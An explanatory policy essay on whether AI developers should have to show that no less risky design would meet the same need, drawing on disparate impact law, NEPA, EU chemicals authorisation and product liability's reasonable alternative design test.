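# Should AI developers have to show that no less risky design would meet the same need?

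## What an alternatives test asks and where the law uses it

An alternatives test is a rule under which a court or regulator judges a design or action by whether a less harmful one would meet the same need. Most safety rules instead set limits on a thing without comparing it to substitutes, such as how much lead a paint may contain or how many metres a car may take to stop. Under an alternatives test, a hiring exam, a highway route or an industrial solvent can fail even though it works and does only modest harm, because something else would have worked about as well and done less harm.

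US discrimination law has included such a test since the 1970s. US environmental law has required federal agencies to study alternatives before they act for about as long, and since 2007 the European Union's chemicals law has allowed certain permits only if no suitable substitute exists. Product liability law and the review of risky pathogen research have related rules.

Whether AI developers should face an alternatives test is an open policy question. A company designing a coding assistant decides how large a model to train, what to leave out of the training data, which tools the model may use, and whether to publish the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter the model. Some of these choices would do nearly the same job at lower risk. Existing rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, mostly do not include such a test. The EU's AI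 Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Neither law makes release depend on a comparison with a less risky design.

### Five parts and a formula

A full alternatives test has five parts. The first three are stating the need that any alternative must meet, assembling a set of candidates, and comparing their risk with that of the original. The fourth is a burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence about alternatives is missing or evenly balanced. The fifth is the legal consequence of the result, which can range from a chapter in a published study to a ban.

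The core of the comparison fits in a formula. Write d for the design under review and A for the set of candidates. Then d fails if some alternative a in A satisfies all of these conditions:

P(a) ≥ P(d) − ε

R(a) ≤ R(d) − δ

C(a) ≤ C(d) + κ

P is performance against the stated need, R is risk, and C is cost. The Greek letters are tolerances, each zero or larger. ε is the largest loss of performance that the law will make people accept for the sake of safety; if it is zero, an alternative has to do the job at least as well as the original. δ is the smallest reduction in risk worth acting on. Without it, a trivial difference or a measurement error could rule out a design. κ is the largest extra cost that the law will impose. Together, ε and κ make up the equivalence standard, the rule on how close an alternative has to come to the original. Legislators and judges nearly always express this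 standard in words, such as "equally effective" or "suitable", and leave the numbers to whoever applies it.

The choice of tolerances can determine whether a model passes. In a hypothetical case, a bank's credit model correctly ranks a borrower who will repay above one who will default 80% of the time, and its approval rate is 12 percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants. A second model ranks borrowers correctly 79% of the time, has an approval gap of 7 points and costs $50,000 more to build. If ε is zero, the second model does not count as an alternative because it is less accurate, so the first model passes. If ε is one point, δ is two points and κ is $100,000, the first model fails.

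The formula treats risk as a single number, a simplification that matters for AI. One language model might be less useful to hackers than another but more prone to give bad medical advice. Someone then has to decide how to weigh the two risks against each other before the second inequality can be applied.

The word "some" gives the opposing sides very unequal tasks. A challenger can show that d fails by finding one alternative that meets all the conditions, while a defender has to show that every member of A misses at least one of them. That is feasible when A is four possible highway routes. It is strictly impossible when A is every model that a team might have trained, because the list is endless and the team would have to train most candidates to measure them. A search that finds no suitable alternative is some evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger if the search was thorough.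 In practice, lawmakers and courts deal with this by limiting A to the alternatives that a challenger names, a "reasonable range", or whatever the applicant and the public bring forward. The same formula can therefore be mild or severe, depending on who draws up the list and who carries the burden of proof.

### Three model laws

A disparate impact claim challenges a neutral practice for its unequal effects on protected groups, and the plaintiff need not prove intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court read disparate impact liability into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, though neither was significantly related to the jobs, and the requirement disqualified Black workers at a higher rate. Congress wrote disparate impact into the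 statute's text in 1991.

The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, describes the steps of a claim at trial in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The worker must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt another practice that would serve its purpose with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call such a practice a less discriminatory alternative. In the formula, R is the size of the disparity, P is how well the practice serves the employer's legitimate purpose, and A contains only the alternatives the worker puts forward.

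Voting law now has a close parallel. As the Office of Legal Counsel reads *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), plaintiffs who claim that a district map dilutes votes by race must submit their own map that achieves all of the state's legitimate objectives just as well. That map is the single example the formula requires. Courts and agencies have also applied disparate impact to housing under the Fair Housing Act and, for decades, to credit under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In credit cases, the challenged practice may well be a statistical model.

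The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, applies to federal agencies, including when they fund or license other parties' projects. An agency that plans a major action with significant environmental effects must write an environmental impact statement. The statement begins with the purpose and need of the proposal, then sets out a reasonable range of alternatives, forecasts their environmental effects and records the harm that no option would avoid. According to the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the statute now limits the range to technically and economically feasible alternatives that meet the purpose and need, and requires agencies to describe any environmental damage that would follow from doing nothing.

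After comparing the alternatives, the agency may still build the more polluting one. Regulations from 1978, which bound agencies until 2025, required the agency to name the alternative it considered environmentally preferable but left it free to choose another.

REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals, goes further for "substances of very high concern". These include chemicals that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, and chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Authorities first place a substance on a candidate list. The European Commission then moves some of the candidates to an authorisation list and gives each a sunset date, after which no company may use the substance without an authorisation for that use. A company that wants to keep using it must include an alternatives analysis in its application. This is a written study of the possible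 substitutes, their risks, and their technical and economic feasibility. Outside parties can also submit information about substitutes. Two expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency give opinions, and the Commission decides.

An applicant can succeed in two ways. If the substance has a safe level of exposure, the company can show that it keeps exposure below that level, which the regulation calls adequate control. It must still submit a substitution plan if it finds a suitable alternative in its own analysis. If the company cannot show adequate control, or the substance has no known safe level, the Commission may grant the authorisation only if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Each authorisation has a review date, so the company has to reassess the alternatives as they improve.

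Each of these laws requires the comparison only in some cases. A Title VII claim fails unless a specific practice causes a disparity. Under NEPA, agencies list "categorical exclusions", types of action that normally have no significant effect, and the Interior Department values these because they keep many actions out of the longer review. REACH requires authorisation only for the substances on its list. A rule for AI would also need a way to limit which models it covers. The obvious criteria are the amount of computation used in training, which lawmakers already use to define frontier models, and a finding that a model has a dangerous capability.

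### Duties to study, duties to switch, and fixed limits

NEPA requires an agency to study the alternatives but not to adopt the least harmful one, and the Supreme Court calls it "a purely procedural statute". Title VII imposes a substantive duty. An employer who refuses a less discriminatory alternative that meets the standard breaks the law, even if its own practice serves a real business purpose. REACH is also substantive where the applicant cannot rely on adequate control. The two substantive laws differ in timing. A REACH applicant has to make its case before it may go on using the substance, while an employer can use a hiring test for years, and the question of alternatives comes up only if someone sues.

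The distinction also affects how much a legislature has to settle in advance. Under a procedural duty, it can leave ε, δ and κ unspecified. The agency lays out the trade-offs and makes a choice it can defend in public. A substantive duty requires someone to set those values, because the outcome depends on them.

Both kinds of duty differ from an absolute limit, R(d) ≤ L, which sets a fixed ceiling L regardless of what substitutes exist. REACH uses both approaches: adequate control is a limit, and the condition about suitable alternatives is a comparison. A product can pass either test and fail the other. A solvent that keeps workers well under the safe exposure level satisfies the limit even if water would clean the parts equally well. If nothing else meets the need, a substance that breaches any sensible limit still passes the comparison, so an alternatives test alone cannot keep it off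 the market unless doing nothing counts as an alternative, and doing nothing seldom meets the stated need. For this reason, REACH also requires that the benefits outweigh the risk.

A limit stays the same until the lawmaker changes it, but a comparison becomes stricter as better designs are invented, so a design that passes this year can fail in two years. Enforcing a limit also requires an estimate of how large a risk is, while a comparison requires ranking the designs and judging whether the gap between them exceeds δ. That is part of the comparison's appeal for AI, where nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a given model contributes to a catastrophe. The safety frameworks that frontier developers have published so far mostly resemble limits. The developer names a threshold, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and commits to particular safeguards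 once a model crosses it.

### Where the laws stand in late 2026

All three model laws have come under pressure since the start of 2025, and the US discrimination rules have changed the most. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and required agencies to review every regulation that imposed it. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect on each rule has depended on how much of the rule was set by statute and how much by agency regulations.

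The retreat from disparate-impact rules has gone furthest in federally funded programmes. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids race discrimination in those programmes, but its ban on disparate impact existed only in regulations. The Justice Department rescinded its regulations on disparate impact on 10 December 2025. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, the department will no longer investigate disparate-impact complaints, though it has signalled that it may infer intentional discrimination from data showing different outcomes. Private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate-impact claims themselves, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that they have no right to sue under those regulations. The Transportation Department rescinded its rules in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds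 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department did so in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The law on credit is more contested. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule that removes disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The bureau now holds that the Act never allowed disparate impact claims. Lenders will face a claim only if there is evidence of intentional bias, such as emails, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Consumer advocates and Democratic lawmakers had objected that the change would make discrimination much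 harder to challenge just as lenders hand more credit decisions to AI. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact, Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The courts may still reverse the credit rule. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged it in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs. This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

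In employment, the test is part of the statute, Title VII, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. The administration has tried to narrow it through an Office of Legal Counsel opinion of 9 June 2026. The opinion concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. Under the opinion, employers could defend any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose, and plaintiffs would have to prove that their alternative is equally effective, with cost included, which amounts to setting ε and κ at zero. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out that the opinion does not amend Title VII and that private and state-law claims survive it. The EEOC has since sent the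 White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

The Office reasons that the alternatives step exists to expose hidden intent, because an employer who rejects an option that is just as good and costs no more probably wanted the disparity. *Griggs* supports a different reading, under which the law prohibits unnecessary harm whatever the employer intended. A developer who releases a riskier model than the job required almost never wants the risk, so an alternatives test for AI would be useful only under the reading based on harm.

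In housing, disparate impact claims do not depend on any regulation, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act permits them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed on 14 January 2026 to delete its rule on how courts and parties should handle such claims and to leave the matter to judges. Comments closed on 13 February, and no final rule seems to have appeared since, which would leave the 2023 rule in force. HUD had already told its staff in September 2025 to put claims of intentional discrimination first, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that repeal would not end protection under the Act but would make it harder to enforce.

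Several states have moved the other way. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* notes that an amendment to New York's human rights law, effective 19 December 2025, states that a practice can be unlawful for its discriminatory effect alone. New Jersey adopted detailed rules the same month, and they cover AI directly. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) defines automated employment decision tools to include any software that aims to automate, aid or replace human decisions relevant to employment. In housing cases, the rules also reverse the usual burden of proof. Once a complainant shows a disparate impact, the landlord or lender has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With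 Broad Reach* (2025). Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare.

NEPA still requires agencies to consider alternatives, but it has lost many of the rules that surrounded that requirement. In 2023 Congress imposed page limits and deadlines on impact statements. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body whose regulations had governed every agency's reviews, withdrew those regulations in April 2025 and made the repeal final on 8 January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures. The Interior Department moved most of its procedures from regulations to a handbook, partly so that it could change them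 faster.

The Supreme Court also loosened judicial control. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had thrown out the approval because the impact statement, more than 3,600 pages long, said too little about the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed. It told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what a statement covers and in how much detail. It added that a court need not overturn an approval because of a flawed statement unless there is reason to think a better one would have changed the agency's decision. Agencies must still study alternatives, but opponents of a project now have less chance of persuading a court that the study fell short.

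REACH has changed least. In April 2026 the EU dropped its planned revision of the regulation, and the authorisation procedure keeps its existing terms, including the condition that no suitable alternative exists.

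## The case for a duty on developers before release

Scholars and advocates who want developers to consider alternatives before release disagree about how much the law should require. Some want a substantive duty to search for a less harmful design and adopt it if it meets the same need. Others would accept a procedural duty to study the system and publish the results.

Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a new language model so that outside scientists can study how it works. It could instead let the scientists run experiments on its own servers, or publish a version trained without detailed virology papers. A substantive duty would require the company to find out whether either option served the scientists well enough and, if one did, would bar it from publishing the original model's weights. Under a procedural duty, the company could publish those weights once it had described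 both options in a public document.

### When a practice counts as necessary

The legal argument for the stronger duty comes from discrimination law. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) start from model multiplicity, which means that many models can have similar accuracy but differ in other ways, including their effects on groups. If such models are as common as they believe, a lending or hiring model with a disparate impact almost always has an equally accurate alternative with less disparate impact. A developer who tracks only accuracy is unlikely to find it.

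The argument then depends on what "necessary" means. Title VII requires an employer to justify a practice with a disparate impact by showing "business necessity". HUD's housing rule requires the practice to be "necessary" to a legitimate interest, and the credit regulation, as it stood in 2024, required a "legitimate business need". Black and colleagues reason that a practice is necessary only if the defendant could not reach its goal another way. A bank cannot call its model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally good model with a smaller racial gap in approvals. So a bank that never searched has not justified its model and should lose even if the plaintiff cannot name an alternative.

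A duty to search for alternative algorithms would add to what the defendant must prove at the second step of a disparate impact case. It would leave the third step unchanged, so a plaintiff could still win by producing an alternative that a reasonable search had missed. The article presents this change as modest. Several federal appeals courts in the early 1970s treated alternatives as part of the employer's defence, and federal guidelines told employers to look into suitable alternatives when they validated a hiring test. But no court had ruled on a duty to search for alternative algorithms when the article appeared.

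Another argument for putting the duty on developers is practical. A team that builds a model already trains and compares many candidates, and it can compare their effects on different groups at the same time. A rejected loan applicant does not know how the model treated other people and has no access to the model, its training data or the computing power to build an alternative. If she had to find a less risky design herself, her case would depend on her resources.

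Searching for alternatives after deployment is also slow. Upstart, an online lender, agreed in 2020 to let an independent monitor look for less discriminatory versions of its model. The monitor took almost two years to find some, and by then Upstart had replaced the model. Two of the article's five authors advised the civil rights group in that agreement.

In 2019, Scherer and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from model multiplicity. Because no procedure is guaranteed to find the least discriminatory model, they thought it unfair to make an employer pay for past harm when a plaintiff later found a better one. They would hold the employer liable only if it had "actually considered and rejected" the alternative, though a court could still order it to change the model from then on. Under that rule, a developer is safest if it never looks for alternatives. Black and colleagues would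 let a developer plead that it did not know of an alternative only if it had made a reasonable search.

### What a reasonable search would involve

Under the proposal, a firm would have to collect or infer the race, sex and other protected characteristics of the people in its data, test the model for disparate impact before and after deployment, search for alternatives while building the model, and have a procedure for deciding when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. Collecting the data is difficult because the federal credit regulation generally barred lenders outside the mortgage market from asking applicants about race. Most lenders would have to estimate race from other information.

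Nobody can search every possible model, so the duty requires only reasonable steps. What is reasonable would depend on the cost of each step, on which practices independent research has shown to work, and on the size of the disparity. Common software already chooses between candidate models by accuracy, and a developer can add a measure of disparity as a tiebreaker at little cost. Gathering new data costs more but may improve accuracy enough to pay for itself. A firm could not justify keeping a discriminatory model by citing the money it had already spent on it. Whether a developer finds an alternative can depend on how many searches it runs. FairPlay, a vendor that works with lenders, found no suitable alternatives in 100 searches but did find some in 300.

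A developer could also defeat the duty by setting too strict a standard of equivalence. If it rejects any model that is even a hundredth of a percentage point less accurate, it will almost never have to switch. Black and colleagues therefore want firms to justify both their measure of performance and the tolerance around it (ε in the formula). They assume equal accuracy for most of the article to show that alternatives exist even under a strict standard, but they do not think the law should always require it. They would have regulators accept a modest loss of accuracy in return for a large reduction in a severe disparity.

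The article expressed hope that federal agencies would put the duty into practice. This was plausible in 2024, since the CFPB had recently directed lenders to develop a process for considering less discriminatory models. Since then, the CFPB, HUD and the EEOC have retreated from disparate impact. Title VII still contains the words "business necessity", but the argument fails under the Office of Legal Counsel's looser reading, because a practice can rationally serve a business purpose even when a fairer one would serve it equally well. New Jersey's housing rules go further than the article proposes, since under them a reasonable search may not be enough to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

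Black and colleagues confine their argument to employment, housing and credit. Their reasoning extends easily to other harms, because a company that exposes the public to a risk it could have avoided without giving anything up has no better claim to necessity than a bank in the same position. The legal basis is harder to extend. Discrimination law requires a bank to show necessity, but the existing laws on frontier models contain no such requirement, so a legislature would have to write one.

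### Precaution when the risk is uncertain

For frontier models, supporters of the stronger duty can appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that where harm could be serious and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay in preventing it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the principle to the possibility that AI causes human extinction. They accept that nobody knows how likely this is, but cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, that human rights law obliges states to protect life, and that together these require states to regulate AI development before the evidence is conclusive.

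This obligation falls on states, and a state could meet it with a fixed limit, a licence or a ban as well as with an alternatives test. Applying it to developers therefore takes a further step. The case for putting the burden on developers is that it gives them a reason to gather evidence. If a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the model is released when there is too little evidence, so the developer has little reason to look for more. Requiring the developer to show that no safer design would meet the same need would instead delay release until it had run tests, and it already has the model and the computers to do so. REACH allocates the burden in much this way for substances of very high concern.

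Adding a comparison also answers the common complaint that the precautionary principle would forbid all new technologies, since almost any of them could conceivably cause a disaster. Under an alternatives test, a developer has to give up a design only if a less risky one would meet the same need. But the alternative has uncertain risks too, and the precautionary principle does not help much in choosing between two poorly understood risks. For example, keeping a model's weights private prevents strangers from removing its safeguards, but also prevents outside researchers from finding flaws that the company has missed.

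### Comparing designs without agreeing on a limit

People also disagree about how much risk from AI is acceptable, but comparing designs can sometimes avoid that dispute. Suppose one legislator would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe, and another only 1 in 10 million. They can still agree that a company should not release the riskier of two models that work equally well and cost the same.

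How far this agreement extends can be worked out. Measure performance and cost in dollars, let R be the probability of a catastrophe, and let L be the loss, in dollars, that a person thinks the catastrophe would cause. That person should prefer the alternative a to the original design d if

L × [R(d) − R(a)] > [P(d) − P(a)] + [C(a) − C(d)]

The left side is the value of the extra safety, and the right side is its price. If the safer design performs at least as well and costs no more, the price is zero or negative, and everyone who thinks the catastrophe would be bad prefers that design. If the price is positive, the answer depends on L, the loss from the catastrophe. Suppose the safer design lowers the probability of catastrophe from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 and sacrifices $4 million in performance. Only someone who puts the loss above $200 billion should prefer it, and the legislators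 may well disagree about how large the loss would be.

The argument therefore supports a duty with a strict equivalence standard, with ε and κ close to zero. A duty that makes developers give up real performance needs some agreement on what safety is worth. Comparing designs also cannot replace limits altogether. Black and colleagues judge each alternative against a baseline model and do not say how large a disparity is tolerable. But they add that some algorithms are so inaccurate and discriminatory that nobody should use them, even if a thorough search finds nothing better.

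### Whether the duty would block useful systems

The main objection to the stronger duty is that it would keep useful systems off the market. A regulator or competitor can always name one more design the developer has not tried, and each round of testing delays the system for people who would benefit from it. Some critics add that the evidence of danger is too weak to justify the delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

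Black and colleagues reply that the duty requires only a reasonable search. A firm that has searched properly, found nothing suitable and recorded its reasons may go ahead. If the equivalence standard is equal accuracy, the firm does not have to accept a less accurate model. The duty then blocks a system only when another would do about as well, and customers get that one instead.

This argument is persuasive for credit and hiring models, which are fairly simple, so a firm can train hundreds of variants at modest cost and rank them by accuracy and disparity. The proposal covers only algorithms because employers cannot compare most other policies so neatly. Frontier models are harder to compare. Each one serves thousands of purposes, and training a second from scratch to see whether it is safer could double the cost of the project. If every possible training run counted as an alternative,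 the duty would stop releases in practice.

The reply works better for choices made late in development, such as which tools a model may use, who gets access to it and whether to publish the weights. A developer can compare these options using a single trained model. Black and colleagues make a similar point about simpler models, where changes that disrupt less of the development process tend to cost less. A duty on frontier developers would be easier to defend if it covered these late choices in full and earlier ones only where the developer had already tested the options on small models.

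### Assess, publish and decide

Most proposals for the weaker duty take the form of an algorithmic impact assessment, a written study of a system's likely effects on people. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) drew up an early version for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They modelled it partly on NEPA and wrote it for government agencies that use software to make or support decisions. Before acquiring a system, an agency would disclose the system's purpose and reach, assess it for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities it affects, and plan how outside researchers could examine it. The public could comment on the assessment and then challenge a poor one before an oversight body or a court. The agency would renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

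The authors illustrate the need with a case from New Orleans. The data analysis company Palantir gave its software to the city's police department for free, which drew less attention from the city council than a purchase would have. After journalists revealed in 2018 that the police were using the software to predict crime, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. The authors believe that an assessment would have brought out the objections before the police started using the software.

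Reisman and colleagues borrowed the requirements for notice, study and public comment from environmental review, but not the duty to consider alternatives. An agency would have to explain why its system would benefit the affected communities on balance, but would not have to compare it with another product or with the staff who did the work before. The proposal is stricter than NEPA in one respect. A successful challenge would stop an agency from using a system that "fails to benefit affected communities", whereas a court applying NEPA does not judge whether a project is worth having.

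In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) considers how such a duty would work inside private firms. An assessment depends on information that only the system's developers have. Selbst concludes that firms will inevitably have some discretion over what they assess and that regulators will need their willing cooperation. He wants assessments to document the decisions made during development and the reasons for them, and he suggests timing this documentation to "pause points", when teams can more easily pass information to outsiders. Such a record would show which alternatives a team happened to weigh. Selbst went further in a 2017 article on predictive policing, proposing that police departments be required to evaluate the effectiveness and discriminatory effects of all the available technologies.

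In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) looked at the history of impact assessments in other fields and concluded that people construct "impacts" rather than simply finding them. Someone has to decide which harms count, how to measure them and who can demand changes as a result. They warn that organisations may choose impacts that are easy for them to measure but have little to do with what people suffer.

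A comparison of designs can favor the wrong one if it measures risk poorly. For example, a developer might measure a chatbot's risk by how often it answers questions from a fixed list of dangerous ones. A redesigned chatbot could answer fewer of those questions but give worse advice to people in a mental health crisis, which nobody had measured. The problem is at least as serious under the stronger duty, because the developer would then have to adopt the design that was worse in practice.

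Among proposals for impact assessments, the European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) contain the clearest requirement to consider alternatives. The institute, an independent body that drafts model legislation, wrote them for public authorities. An authority first scores its system's risk with a questionnaire that adds points for features such as irreversible effects and subtracts points for precautions such as consulting the people affected. If the risk is at least substantial, the authority must write a report that covers, among many other things, "whether there are reasonable alternatives to the envisaged system". High-risk systems also go to an independent expert board and then to public consultation for at least 30 days, after which the authority must give a reasoned final opinion.

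The authority still makes the decision. The drafters stress that the procedure ends in "a report and not a licence". A supervisor can have a system stopped only if the authority has not assessed it properly. An assessment that left out alternatives would presumably be inadequate, but the authority could probably identify a safer alternative, decide against it and still have assessed the system properly.

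Governments have already tried versions of the weaker duty. Canada requires its agencies to complete a checklist-style assessment of their algorithms, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. A 2019 bill in the US Congress would have required companies with many users to complete assessments.

Casper and colleagues argue for procedural duties on frontier developers. They distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do, from procedural rules, which govern how they do it. They argue that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt procedural ones immediately, because procedural rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 goals include registering models with the government and reporting on risks and the measures taken against them. They do not include a comparison of alternative designs,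 though it would fit their reasoning well. A legislature that wanted to impose a substantive duty later would need to know how often safer designs exist and what they cost, and developers currently have little reason to publish that information.

### The paperwork problem

Black and colleagues object that audits and impact assessments mostly produce documents that no one is required to act on. Reisman and colleagues admit that without oversight an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". A developer that has already settled on a design can easily satisfy a duty to discuss alternatives by describing two bad ones, rejecting both and publishing the result.

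The best reply is that documents matter when people with power can read them. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff may later obtain the document. A duty to document takes away that option. A developer that has recorded a safer design and released the riskier one knows that a court may see the record after an accident. For this reason, Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 allowed this.

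The strength of the reply depends on the details of the rule. Reisman and colleagues would give the public a way to challenge an assessment, and the European Law Institute would give the supervisor and the courts power over authorities that skip one. A rule that required only publication would depend on journalists, customers and future plaintiffs to use the reports. They might manage with a credit model, because outsiders can check its results against loan data. But they would struggle to tell whether a frontier developer had left out its best alternative, because the evidence would be in experiments that only the developer had seen.

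### What separates the two camps

Supporters of both duties agree that developers know far more about their designs than anyone else. Selbst concludes that regulators need firms' cooperation and should ask for documents that firms can readily produce, whereas Black and colleagues conclude that the firm should have to prove it searched for alternatives. A firm that does not want to comply can evade either duty, by writing a thin report under the weaker one or by defining its need so narrowly under the stronger one that no alternative qualifies. Regulators therefore need staff who understand the technology well enough to notice either tactic.

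The deeper disagreement is about who decides what safety is worth, which in practice means who sets the tolerances ε, δ and κ. People who expect officials to set them badly or too early will prefer to leave the choice to the developer and rely on publication. Others will want someone other than the developer to decide, because the developer earns the revenue from a release while strangers bear much of the risk.

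A legislature could start with the weaker duty and move to the stronger one if the published studies showed that developers were passing over cheap, safe alternatives. Some opponents of documentation duties fear this progression. Casper and colleagues respond that if it happened, it would be because policymakers had found the evidence convincing.

Publication might be enough if a safer design had no drawbacks, since a developer would have little to gain by refusing it. But the parties may disagree about whether it has any. Upstart's monitor judged its alternative models close enough to the original to serve the same purpose. The company replied that the monitor's approach would make its models unacceptably less accurate and declined to adopt it. The monitor had no power to settle the question, and the two sides jointly asked regulators for guidance on when a lender should adopt a less discriminatory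 model.

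## The case for leaving alternatives to the courts after harm

A court could settle a dispute like the one between Upstart and its monitor, so some people would leave the comparison of designs to lawsuits. A developer could release whatever system it chose. If the system injured someone, a judge or jury would then ask whether a safer design had been available.

Courts face a narrower question after an injury than a regulator does before release. The regulator has to consider every risk a general-purpose model might pose and every design that might lower it, while a jury hears about one injury, a few features of the product and the alternatives the plaintiff names. Useful products also reach the market without waiting for approval, and the plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal emails and test results in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over evidence.

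Supporters also expect the prospect of lawsuits to influence designs before harm occurs, because a developer that will have to pay for avoidable injuries has a reason to prevent them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, relies on this argument in its model bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. According to the bill's findings, inconsistent court rulings on software have left developers without "clear ex ante incentives to avoid causing harm".

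### How a court decides that a design is defective

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack, a court can compare it with the manufacturer's design. A design defect is harder to identify because every unit came out as the manufacturer intended, so the court needs another standard.

Many states use the reasonable alternative design test. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The best-known statement of the test is in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998.

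Suppose a carpenter loses a finger to a table saw with no blade guard. She names the missing guard as the defect and calls an engineer to describe one that would have worked. The engineer doesn't have to build it, but has to show that a manufacturer could have fitted it when the saw was sold. The carpenter also has to persuade the jury that the guard would have been worth its cost and any loss of function, would not have created equal dangers elsewhere, and would have prevented or lessened her injury.

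Deciding whether the guard was worth its cost means weighing risk against utility, as in the earlier inequality for comparing designs. Suppose a chatbot company could add a filter that ends conversations about suicide methods. The filter would cost the company $2 million a year, and its mistaken interruptions of nurses and novelists would cost users another $3 million. If the jury valued a life at $10 million, leaving the filter out would make the design defective if it would have prevented one death a year, but the company would win if it would have prevented only one every four years, since the benefit would then be $2.5 million a year.

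The jury weighs the design change rather than the whole product, so a chatbot that helps millions of people can still be defective if a cheap filter would have saved a few of them. No one sets the tolerances ε, δ and κ in advance. Jurors decide what counts as too much cost or too little safety, usually without putting numbers on either, and another jury may decide differently.

The older, rival consumer expectations test requires no proof of an alternative design. Under this test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for a soda bottle that explodes, but it is less useful for complicated products, since few drivers have any expectation about how a car's frame should crumple at 40 miles an hour. It could work well for some claims about chatbots and less well for others. Most parents would not expect a homework helper to discuss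 suicide methods with their child, but ordinary users may have no clear expectation about how often a language model should make mistakes.

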